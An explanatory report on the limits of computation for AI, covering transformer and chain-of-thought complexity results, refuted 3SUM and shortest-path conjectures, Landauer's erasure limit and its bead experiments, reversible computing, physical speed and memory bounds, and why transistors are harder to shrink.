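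The theorem's basic idea is right, since nothing can do a trillion-step job in a billion steps, but the theorem overstates it. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N² × d only if n exceeds d, which is 3,072 for this Llama model. The argument gives no reason to expect failure on smaller cubic tasks. The formula also leaves out the operations that grow more slowly with N, which are nearly all of the operations for short prompts. With 17 tokens, N² × d is under a million, while Sikka and Sikka measured about 120,000 times as many operations. Most of the rest come from multiplying each token's numbers by the model's three billion weights.

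The claim about checking fails for one of their own examples, matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices, but in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the answer in about n² steps. The checker multiplies the supposed product by a random list of numbers, multiplies the same list by the two original matrices in turn, and sees whether the results agree. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so after twenty checks the chance of missing an error is at most about one in a million.

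The biggest difficulty is that all these figures are for one pass through the network. A model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so writing 10,000 tokens of working before answering takes far more computation than answering at once.

### What intermediate steps add

A transformer that answers immediately sends its input through a fixed number of layers. It handles all the tokens in parallel, which suits GPUs, but it cannot carry out a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) gives a precise form of this limit. If the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, then circuits of fixed depth can do everything it can do without intermediate steps. The depth of these circuits stays the same however long the input is, and their gates can take a majority vote among any number of inputs.

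These circuits seem to be weak. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the result as evidence that a transformer of this kind can't directly tell whether a path connects two points in a network. It is only evidence, because nobody has proved that the circuits can't do this. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nobody yet knows whether the circuits can solve every problem that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time.

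Intermediate steps, or "chain of thought", remove the restriction. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much transformers gain from writing more tokens before the answer. The table combines its results with a later one that Kolaitis and Sengupta report for models with no limit on the number of tokens.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
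|---|---|
| None | At most what the fixed-depth circuits can |
| About log n | At most what a Turing machine can with about log n squares of working tape |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, and nothing that takes a Turing machine much more than n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

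In the proof for the longer chains, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, writing one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer can't change earlier tokens, so it has no tape to update and must reconstruct the part it needs from those tokens. It adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's current square, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote then.

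These results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume a somewhat idealised form of attention, the operation that combines information across tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can also imitate any Turing machine.

Sikka and Sikka considered reasoning models, which write out long chains of this sort, and gave two reasons why they don't expect them to escape those limits. The first is that each pass is as limited as before, and a single step of the task may be too much for it. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids this problem for any polynomial-time task by cutting the task into steps small enough for one pass. The second is that models can't write nearly enough tokens for many tasks, which is a fair objection. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack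 of discs between pegs, takes 1,048,575 moves with twenty discs. A model that wrote out every move would fill a context window of a million tokens before it finished. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that a polynomial number of passes through a large model will often be impractical.

A person wouldn't write out a million moves either, but a program of about ten lines can print them in seconds. A model that can write and run programs can leave the work to an ordinary processor. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems can do more than a single model. With tools, the number of steps a system can run depends on how much computing someone will pay for, so cheaper hardware raises it.

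### Lower bounds that nobody has proved

Arguments like Sikka and Sikka's also assume that a task needs as many steps as it seems to. Sikka and Sikka cite a 1965 theorem which guarantees that some problems need more than any given amount of time, without showing which ones. For most problems people care about, the usual estimate of the steps needed comes from the best known method, and a better one may exist. In 1969, for example, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. By applying it repeatedly to larger matrices, he made the number of steps for n × n matrices grow more slowly than n³. The exponent is now below 2.372, although AI chips mostly use the schoolbook method because the faster ones have large overheads.

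Another task on Sikka and Sikka's list is all-pairs shortest paths, finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. A related problem, 3SUM, asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. Over decades, researchers had sped up both methods by less than any fixed power of n. Computer scientists came to assume that no larger speedup was possible for either problem, and used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems were also hard.

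In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) disproved both assumptions by giving algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results with proof-verification software. The two researchers simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

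Both problems reduce to multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one when only some entries of the product are needed. Suppose the full product has N² entries, each a sum of D terms, and only N²/√D of the entries are needed. Computing those one at a time takes about N² × √D operations, and the best earlier way to compute the whole product takes at least N². The new algorithm uses a recursive method from 1982 but skips every branch that leads only to unneeded entries. If D is small enough compared with N, this takes about N²/D^0.063 operations, fewer than the N² needed to write down the full product.

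The practical gain is negligible so far. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than n², and n would need about 376 digits for the new exponent to halve the work. These figures ignore the algorithm's fixed overheads, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. They expect better exponents. On 17 November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a much simpler algorithm for 3SUM, about five pages long. The same approach refuted a similar conjecture about finding k numbers that add up to zero, for every odd k. Six weeks earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed the conjecture for larger k as open.

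Earlier proofs that 3SUM takes about n² steps covered only algorithms that test combinations of three numbers at a time, and the new algorithms work differently. Similarly, the strongest limits on transformers apply to models that answer without intermediate steps, and developers got round them by letting the models write those steps out.

Other conjectures have not been refuted, including the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis is that no method reduces the 2 to a smaller fixed number for all such formulas. Alman and Vassilevska Williams give reasons to think that refuting it would need different techniques.

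### Hard in the worst case

Even if every remaining conjecture is true, most of them are about the worst case. Calling a problem intractable usually means that every method is slow on *some* inputs, which may never come up in practice. In 2006, David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 points, taken from chip manufacturing. Sikka and Sikka give the travelling salesman problem as an example of a task whose answers are too hard to check, but Applegate and Cook's team proved that their route was the shortest. Their software rules out huge numbers of routes at once, without looking at them individually.

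Finding a nearly optimal answer may take far fewer steps than finding the best one. Suppose someone wants to choose, from a list of a million numbers, those whose total comes as close as possible to a target without exceeding it. Trying every choice would mean checking 2^1,000,000 combinations. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a method that gets within a fraction ε of the best total in about n + (1/ε)² steps, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the length of the list. Their own results lower the exponent 2 slightly. For an answer within 1 percent, (1/ε)² is only 10,000. For some hard problems, though, even a rough approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer.

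The same distinction matters for proofs that language models must hallucinate. Some use the argument behind the halting problem to construct, for any given model, questions it gets wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts such theorems but disputes their practical importance. A model that answered one prompt of each length wrongly would make infinitely many mistakes, but hardly anyone would ever encounter them.

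Cryptography, by contrast, needs problems that are hard almost every time. If a modern cipher is as secure as its designers believe, no AI on any classical hardware that anyone could build will break it by computing alone. That would limit AI, but it would limit people at least as much, and human brains, which are also physical systems, became intelligent despite it.

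## What do the laws of physics allow any computer to do?

The laws of physics set a minimum amount of heat released by erasing a bit, a maximum number of steps per second for a given amount of energy, and a maximum number of bits that a given region of space can hold. These limits apply to every device, including kinds not yet invented. Chips are so far from these limits that the limits are useful mainly for comparison, but the speed of light and the need to remove heat already constrain computers of ordinary size.

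### The least heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat when it erases information. Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, such as 0, regardless of its old value, so that nobody can work out the old value from the new one.

The argument rests on entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. For W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln is the natural logarithm. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has twice as many possible arrangements as a bit that is certainly 0. Erasing it halves that number and lowers its entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy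 Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses this second figure as a benchmark for learning machines.

A single gas molecule in a box gives the same number. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. To erase this bit, someone removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so compressing it from V to V/2 takes kT ln 2 of work, which leaves the box as heat.

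Logic gates lose information too. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, give the bound for any computation that keeps only its output:

E ≥ kT ln 2 × (H_in − H_out)

H_in and H_out are the information in the input and the output, in bits. Two random input bits to a NAND gate contain 2 bits of information. The output is 1 three times out of four, so it contains only 0.81 bits. The gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules on average.

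Cooling a computer does not lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit once refrigeration is included. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy needed at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator that moves that heat into a room at 300 kelvin needs at least 99 joules of work for every joule it removes. The minimum total is therefore exactly kT ln 2, with T at room temperature.

### Testing the limit with a bead in water

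The limit went untested for half a century because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to measure directly. Physicists eventually found that they could film a tiny particle's path and, if they knew the forces on it, calculate the heat it gives off.

Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, were the first to test the limit this way. Their bit was a silica bead, two micrometres wide, in water. A laser beam that jumped between two points 10,000 times per second gave the bead two wells to sit in, about a micrometre apart, with a barrier between them. One well stood for 0 and the other for 1. They erased the bit in three steps:

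1. They lowered the barrier over one second, from more than 8kT to 2.2kT, so that random kicks from water molecules could carry the bead across.
2. For up to 40 seconds, they moved the whole cell of water, so that the drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well.
3. They stopped pushing and raised the barrier again over one second.

They used the same procedure whichever well the bead started in, and typically averaged over more than 600 cycles. Quick erasures released several times the minimum heat. As the push became slower, the average heat fell and levelled off at the Landauer limit. In a longer account, *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) fitted a curve to the results and found that infinitely slow erasure would release 0.72kT, against a theoretical 0.693kT. The limit holds only for the average. Some single runs released less, and a few even absorbed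 heat, because the random motion of the water molecules happened to do the work.

There was a complication. The bead ended up in the wrong well about one time in twenty, and imperfect erasure has a lower minimum. If the procedure succeeds with probability r, the limit is

Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

which is only 0.49kT when r is 0.95. Bérut and colleagues got round this by averaging over the runs that ended in the right well.

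Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, regarded the earlier experiment as a test of partial erasure and ran a cleaner one. A computer tracked a fluorescent particle and adjusted the voltages around it every 10 milliseconds, imitating two wells with a barrier of 13kT between them. In the slow limit, full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier but never pushed the particle, so it could end in either well. The number of possible states stayed at two, and the work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This control is the most convincing part of the evidence because it ties the work to the loss of a state rather than to the handling of the particle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a similar result with electric charge. Moving charge across a resistor can dissipate much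 less than kT ln 2 if the move erases no known information.

The figure kT ln 2 also assumes that the two states are alike. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which one well gave the particle more room than the other, and erasing the bit took less than kT ln 2 on average. This is consistent with the second law because the roomier state has more entropy of its own.

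### Norton's objection

The philosopher of physics John Norton has disputed Landauer's principle since the 1990s because he thinks the usual derivation misuses entropy. A bead in the left well has as much room to move as a bead in the right well, so in his view a memory full of random data has the same entropy as a blank one. Somebody's ignorance of which well the bead is in isn't a thermodynamic property of the bead. Norton traces the k ln 2 to the first step of the standard procedure, which lowers the barrier and lets the bead wander irreversibly. He sees no proof that every erasure needs such a step.

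Norton (2013), in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, adds that the standard theory leaves out a larger cost. According to that theory, a process wastes as little energy as one likes if it runs slowly enough. But a molecular process that is nearly in balance is about as likely to run backwards as forwards, because random thermal motion swamps any gentle push. To make it finish, someone has to spend free energy, which is energy available to do work. If a step uses up an amount ΔF, then

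P(end) / P(start) = e^(ΔF/kT)

where the two probabilities are those of finding the system at the end of the step and back at its start. Spending 3kT gives odds of only 20 to 1, and spending 25kT gives odds of 7 × 10¹⁰ to 1. Norton argues that every step incurs this cost, whether or not it erases anything. The minimum energy for a computation would then depend on how many steps the machine takes and not on their logic.

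Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *Some Like It Hot*, answered the point about entropy. They grant that someone who knows a bit's value can reset it without loss, by leaving a 0 alone and moving a 1. But that person or circuit still holds a record of the value, so the information has only moved. A real computer uses the same procedure to reset a bit whatever its value. Norton replied that this describes familiar computers but does not prove that all possible computers must work this way.

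Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, supplied a proof that neither ignores fluctuations nor assumes that any process is reversible. Suppose one procedure takes two distinguishable states to the same final state, and creates entropy δ₁ or δ₂ depending on which it started from. Then

e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) ≤ 1

Either δ₁ or δ₂ can be small, but only if the other is large. If δ₁ is 0.1k, for example, then δ₂ is at least 2.35k. Their average is never below k ln 2.

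In their joint note *On Norton's “…Shook…” and Myrvold's “Shakin'…”* (2023), Myrvold and Norton agreed that their results are compatible. Myrvold counts the entropy that arises in the memory, and Norton also counts the entropy that the apparatus driving it must create to avoid slipping backwards. The bead experiments cannot settle who is right about the total, because they deliberately exclude the energy used by the laser, camera and computer. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), Norton accepts a positive minimum for "strong" erasure, which leaves no trace of the old value anywhere. For "weak" erasure, which may leave a trace in the surroundings, he finds no minimum apart from what is needed to suppress fluctuations.

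For hardware, Norton's argument mostly raises the minimum energy that a computer must dissipate. It would add at least a few kT to every step of any molecular-scale computer, including steps that erase nothing. Chips dissipate far more than even this higher minimum. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a 5-nanometre transistor dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per logical operation, which is a thousand times an allowance of 25kT per step (about 10⁻¹⁹ joules).

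### Why real erasure costs more

A computer reaches the Landauer limit only by erasing infinitely slowly, as *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control* (2020) points out. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out the least work for erasing a bit in a fixed time, supposing that the experimenter can shape the forces on it at will. Unless the erasure is very fast, the extra cost is inversely proportional to the time t:

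W ≈ kT ln 2 + B/t

The constant B depends on the device and on how well the experimenter chooses the forces. On the curve that Bérut and colleagues fitted to their results, a 40-second push releases 0.9kT and a 5-second push releases 2.3kT.

Those times are long because the bead is large and water is viscous. The natural unit of time for such a bit is d²/D, where d is the distance between the wells and D measures how quickly the particle diffuses. It was about 15 seconds in the experiment by Jun and colleagues. If the wells were a thousand times closer together and D stayed the same, the unit would be a million times shorter. A small bit can therefore be fast and still give off little excess heat, but doubling the speed of any given device roughly doubles its excess heat.

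Bits also have to keep their values between operations. In the trap that Bérut and colleagues built, the bead would have hopped out of its well about once every 3,000 seconds with an 8kT barrier, and about once every 10 seconds with a 2.2kT barrier. The average wait grows as e^(E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. If thermal motion gives a bit a billion chances per second to escape, a barrier of about 40kT will hold it for ten years on average. Losing only about one bit in a billion over those ten years requires a barrier of about 61kT. A device could in principle recover the energy it uses to raise a barrier, but ordinary chips turn that energy into heat nearly every time they switch.

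Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, combine speed and reliability in one inequality. It applies to computers that use thermal noise to find answers. To invert a matrix, for instance, such a computer turns the entries into the stiffness of springs between moving parts, lets the parts jiggle, and measures how their movements correlate. The correlations give the inverse. Setting up the springs in a hurry wastes energy, and measuring for too short a time leaves a larger error. If the whole job takes time t and the computer spends a fraction q of it measuring, the wasted energy W satisfies

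W × t × (1 − q) ≥ C

where C depends on the temperature, the friction and how far the parts' behaviour has to shift. Suppose a designer raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 and keeps t the same. The squared error falls by less than half, and the minimum waste rises fivefold. Reaching the bound exactly would require knowing the answer beforehand, so Rolandi and colleagues also designed methods that come close without it.

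They add that real devices have further overheads, such as leaking current, precise timing and moving data, which together usually raise energy use many orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit. The calculation by D'Ambrosia and colleagues shows how small that limit is. They studied fitting a straight line to data points, where the minimum energy is nearly proportional to the number of points, because the computer discards them once it has the slope. A billion points, each a pair of FP16 numbers, contain at most 32 billion bits, and the minimum energy to erase them is about 10⁻¹⁰ joules. Because the data are noisy, beyond some number of points the improvement in the line may be worth less than the extra energy, even at the limit.

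### Computing without erasing

Erasing a bit dissipates energy because it merges two states into one, so a computation that never merges states is not subject to the Landauer limit. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed how to rearrange any computation so that every step can run backwards. Yves Lecerf had shown in a 1963 paper that Turing machines could work reversibly, but Reilly and Lloyd found only one citation of it from the next three decades.

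An ordinary NAND gate can't run backwards, because an output of 1 may come from any of three inputs. The Toffoli gate, which bears the name of the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, avoids the problem by having as many outputs as inputs:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c ⊕ ab)

It passes a and b through unchanged, and it flips c if a and b are both 1. The input 110 becomes 111, the input 111 becomes 110, and the other six inputs stay as they are. Every output comes from exactly one input, and a second Toffoli gate restores the original bits. If c starts as 1, the third output is the NAND of a and b:

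| a, b, c before | a, b, c after | NAND of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

Since NAND gates are enough to build any circuit, Toffoli gates are too, given a supply of bits with known values. But unlike an ordinary NAND gate, the Toffoli version keeps a and b along with the result, so a long computation would fill the memory with leftover bits. Erasing them would use the energy that the reversible gates had saved.

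Bennett's solution is to run the computation forwards and keep all the leftovers, copy the answer onto blank bits, and then run the computation backwards, which turns the leftovers into blanks again:

(input, blank, blank) → (input, leftovers, blank) → (input, leftovers, answer) → (input, blank, answer)

Copying is reversible if the destination is blank. A gate that turns (a, c) into (a, c ⊕ a) copies a into the second bit when c is 0, and applying the gate again removes the copy.

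For example, three Toffoli gates can check whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. The first gate writes the product ab to a bit w that starts at 0. The second writes wc, which is the answer, to another bit that starts at 0. The third repeats the first, which resets w to 0. This clears w without erasing information, because a and b still determine what w held.

The method roughly doubles the running time, and the leftover bits take up memory in proportion to the number of steps. A job with 10¹⁵ gate operations could leave about 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. An AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would produce more than that every second, since each FLOP takes many gate operations.

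In 1989 Bennett published a way to save memory by taking more time. The computer stores snapshots of its progress and removes an old one by reversing the steps that produced it from an earlier snapshot. To complete a job, it runs the first half, runs the second half, and then runs the first half in reverse to clear the snapshot in the middle. It splits each half in the same way, so doubling the length of a job triples the work. For a job of 1,024 equal segments, the computer needs at most 11 snapshots at once, besides the starting point, but it has to run 59,049 segments, forwards or in reverse.

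Reversible computing also uses energy in other ways. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that a system can appear arbitrarily efficient if its blank bits are supplied from outside and the energy used to prepare them isn't counted. Errors add entropy, and according to Reilly and Lloyd, correcting them means discarding random bits, which dissipates kT ln 2 per bit. With one error per million steps, this is only about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of the Landauer limit per step, but the total grows with the length of the computation. Fast steps still dissipate more energy than slow ones, and if Norton is right about fluctuations, even a step that erases nothing dissipates several kT. Even if physics permits reversible chips that beat ordinary ones, whether engineers can build them is a separate question.

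### The fastest possible steps

Energy also limits speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with one definite energy never changes in a way that anyone could observe. Change requires a superposition of different energies, and a higher average energy allows faster change. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system takes at least h/4E to move from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. If each step of a computation is a change of this kind, then

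steps per second ≤ 4E/h

One joule allows up to 6 × 10³³ steps per second. The computer doesn't use up this energy, so it can reuse the same joule for later steps. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change the total number of steps per second, because each processor has less energy and runs proportionally more slowly.

At ordinary speeds, this bound matters much less than the Landauer limit. A bit that flips three billion times per second needs only 5 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, less than a five-thousandth of the heat from erasing one bit at room temperature. The two amounts are equal at about 17 trillion flips per second.

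The theorem limits how fast one state can turn into another, and applying it to computing requires a further assumption. In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan described idealised quantum systems that compute faster than 4E/h would suggest. He argued that a firm limit on computing speed also depends on how densely a system can store information and how fast signals can travel.

Hans Bremermann proposed an earlier version of the limit in 1962. By combining E = mc² with Planck's constant, he concluded that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram. This is a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin figure for the same energy. A computer as heavy as the Earth that ran at Bremermann's limit for ten billion years would process about 2.6 × 10⁹² bits. That is fewer than the number of ways to set 308 yes-or-no variables, so no computer of that size could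 try them all in that time. The physical limit therefore makes the results about exponential growth matter in practice for problems where nobody finds a better method than trying every possibility.

### How much information fits in a space

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on memory. A system with total energy E, including the energy of its mass, that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

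2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h/2π. Bekenstein's argument relies on black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. Anything that falls into a black hole takes its entropy out of reach and makes the hole slightly larger. If a small, light object could hold unlimited entropy, dropping it in would reduce the total, contrary to the second law.

The Bekenstein bound limits a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, compared with the 8 × 10¹² bits a one-terabyte drive holds. Black holes reach the bound, but ordinary matter holds far less than it allows.

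### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In 2000 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, used these limits to describe the most powerful computer that could have a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is

E = mc² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules

and the Margolus–Levitin bound gives

4E/h = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

A chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need more than a trillion times the age of the universe to match one second of this, even if each FLOP counts as ten thousand simple operations.

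Lloyd's machine is an upper limit without a design, and nobody could build it. The figure assumes that all the energy in the computer's mass takes part in the computation, so the kilogram could not remain ordinary matter. As pure radiation in one litre, it would have a temperature of about 600 million degrees and as much energy as 21 million tons of TNT. No known material could contain it, let alone control it to run a program. If the radiation could escape through the surface, the computer would emit nearly as much power as the Sun and lose all its energy in less than a nanosecond.

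Adding mass can't increase computing power indefinitely, because a large enough collection of objects collapses into a black hole. Roberts estimates in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that this would happen with about 10³⁷ GPUs. The estimate is meant to show that computing power has a limit, but Roberts doubts that such a limit matters for AI as a practical technology.

Lloyd's computer would also have a severe communication problem. It could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and each would flip about ten billion times in the time light took to cross the container. For nearly all the work, each part would therefore have to use only results from its immediate neighbourhood.

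### Light delay and heat removal

Ordinary computers have the same problem in a milder form. At a clock speed of 3 GHz, one cycle lasts a third of a nanosecond, and light travels 10 centimetres in that time. A signal that must go out and back within one cycle can therefore reach at most 5 centimetres. Real signals are slower, and in optical fibre they travel at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Even in a vacuum, light takes a microsecond, or 3,000 cycles, to cross a data centre 300 metres long, and 10 million cycles to travel between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

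Roberts notes that the typical distance between GPUs grows with the square root of a cluster's floor area, so a data centre with four times the area has about twice the delay. The delay limits how soon one part of a computer can use another part's results, but not how much work the whole computer can do, since a chip can work on something else while it waits. It matters most for long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. If each step needs a reply from the far end of that 300-metre building, the computer can't take more than 500,000 of these steps per second, however fast its chips are.

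Engineers can shorten the distances by packing the parts closer together, ideally in three dimensions, but heat limits how far they can go. A solid block of circuits produces heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surface. A cube with sides twice as long produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface area, so each square centimetre has to carry away twice as much heat.

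A chip that has an area of 8 square centimetres and draws 1,000 watts gives off 125 watts per square centimetre if all the heat leaves through one face. If fifty such chips were stacked and could lose heat only through the top, the top would have to give off 6,250 watts per square centimetre, about as much as the surface of the Sun emits. Channels of coolant between the layers would help a great deal, but they take up space, and the coolant has to enter and leave through the outside of the stack.

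The number of operations per second that a computer can perform with a given cooled surface therefore depends on how much heat each operation releases. If cooling removes 100 watts per square centimetre and each operation releases 10⁻¹⁶ joules, the computer can perform at most 10¹⁸ operations per second for each square centimetre of cooled surface. If each operation instead erased one bit at the Landauer limit, the maximum would be 3.5 × 10²².

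## Why are transistors getting harder to shrink?

For about forty years, chipmakers reduced the heat from each operation mainly by making transistors smaller, which also made them faster and cheaper. From around 2005, making them smaller no longer brought all these benefits together. Transistors have kept shrinking, but each reduction in size brings a smaller improvement and costs more, partly because of physical limits and partly because working around those limits is expensive.

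### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. Samavedam recounts in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic Scaling* that Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number would double every year, then revised this to every two years in 1975. Moore was predicting the number of components that gave the lowest cost per component, so his law was partly about money from the start. To fit twice as many transistors into the same area, engineers have to shrink their length and width to about 0.7 of the old size, since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly a half.

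Moore's law doesn't cover speed or energy. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what would happen to both if engineers shrank every dimension of a transistor and lowered its supply voltage by the same factor. The energy that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

C × V²

where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the circuit stores per volt. Capacitance falls in proportion to size. If the voltage falls too, the energy per switch drops to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third. The chip then has twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, and still gives off the same heat per square centimetre. If the voltage stays where it is, the heat doubles.

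| Change per generation, with dimensions at 0.7 | Voltage also at 0.7 | Voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.34 | × 0.7 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

Engineers call the middle column Dennard scaling. It began to slow down around 2005, according to *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* from imec, a Belgian research institute where the big chipmakers and toolmakers develop future technology together. By then, supply voltages had fallen to a little over 1 volt, from 5 volts around 1990. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* reports that two decades later they still have not dropped below 0.7 volts. Chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chip, so they kept them at a few gigahertz and used the extra transistors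 for more cores.

### The 60-millivolt limit

The voltage stopped falling because of how a transistor turns off. A silicon channel connects two terminals, the source and the drain. A thin layer of insulator separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. (This gate is part of a single transistor, unlike a logic gate such as NAND, which contains several transistors.) When the transistor is off, electrons in the source face an energy barrier in the channel. Voltage on the gate lowers the barrier and lets them through.

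Some electrons get over the barrier anyway, because they have thermal energy, just as the bead in the laser trap sometimes hopped out of its well. The fraction with enough energy to cross a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT). A gate voltage V lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron. Until the transistor is fully on, therefore, the current grows at most as

e^(qV/kT)

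To change the current tenfold, qV/kT has to change by ln 10, which is 2.303. At 300 kelvin, kT/q is 0.0259 volts, so the gate voltage has to change by

(kT/q) × ln 10 = 0.0259 × 2.303 ≈ 0.060 volts

This 60-millivolt limit depends only on temperature and constants of nature, so better manufacturing can't lower it. It rises with temperature, to about 71 millivolts for a chip running at 85 °C.

A transistor's threshold is the voltage at which it turns on. Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors, and each leaks a billionth of an ampere when it is off. At 0.7 volts, the leakage adds up to 70 watts. If the designer lowers the threshold by 60 millivolts, each transistor leaks ten times as much, and the chip gives off 700 watts even when idle. The designer could keep the threshold and lower only the supply voltage, but that would leave less voltage to drive the current, so the chip would run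 more slowly.

If Dennard scaling had continued from 1.2 volts in 2005, with one step every two years, the supply voltage would have reached about 0.034 volts by 2025. Even the full supply voltage would then change a transistor's current less than fourfold, so its on and off states would be barely distinguishable.

### Short channels and thin insulators

Sixty millivolts is the best case, in which the gate alone determines the height of the barrier. In a short channel, the source and drain are close enough to affect the barrier too. If only two thirds of a change in gate voltage reaches the barrier, the transistor needs 90 millivolts per tenfold change in current. The drain voltage also lowers the barrier, so the transistor leaks even with no voltage on its gate.

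For years engineers strengthened the gate's grip by thinning the insulator between it and the channel. By the early 2000s this layer of silicon dioxide was about 1.2 nanometres thick, or around five layers of atoms, and electrons were passing straight through it. Quantum mechanics allows this. An electron can turn up on the far side of a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, which physicists call tunnelling. The probability is roughly

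e^(−2d√(2mφ)/ħ)

where d is the barrier's thickness, φ is its height above the electron's energy, and m is the electron's effective mass in the material. With typical values for silicon dioxide, the current through the insulator grows tenfold for every 0.2 nanometres that engineers remove.

In 2007, Intel reduced the leakage of electrons through the transistor's gate insulator by switching from silicon dioxide to a material based on hafnium. This material stores more charge per volt than silicon dioxide of the same thickness, so a layer several times as thick gives the gate the same control over the current, and far fewer electrons tunnel through the thicker layer.

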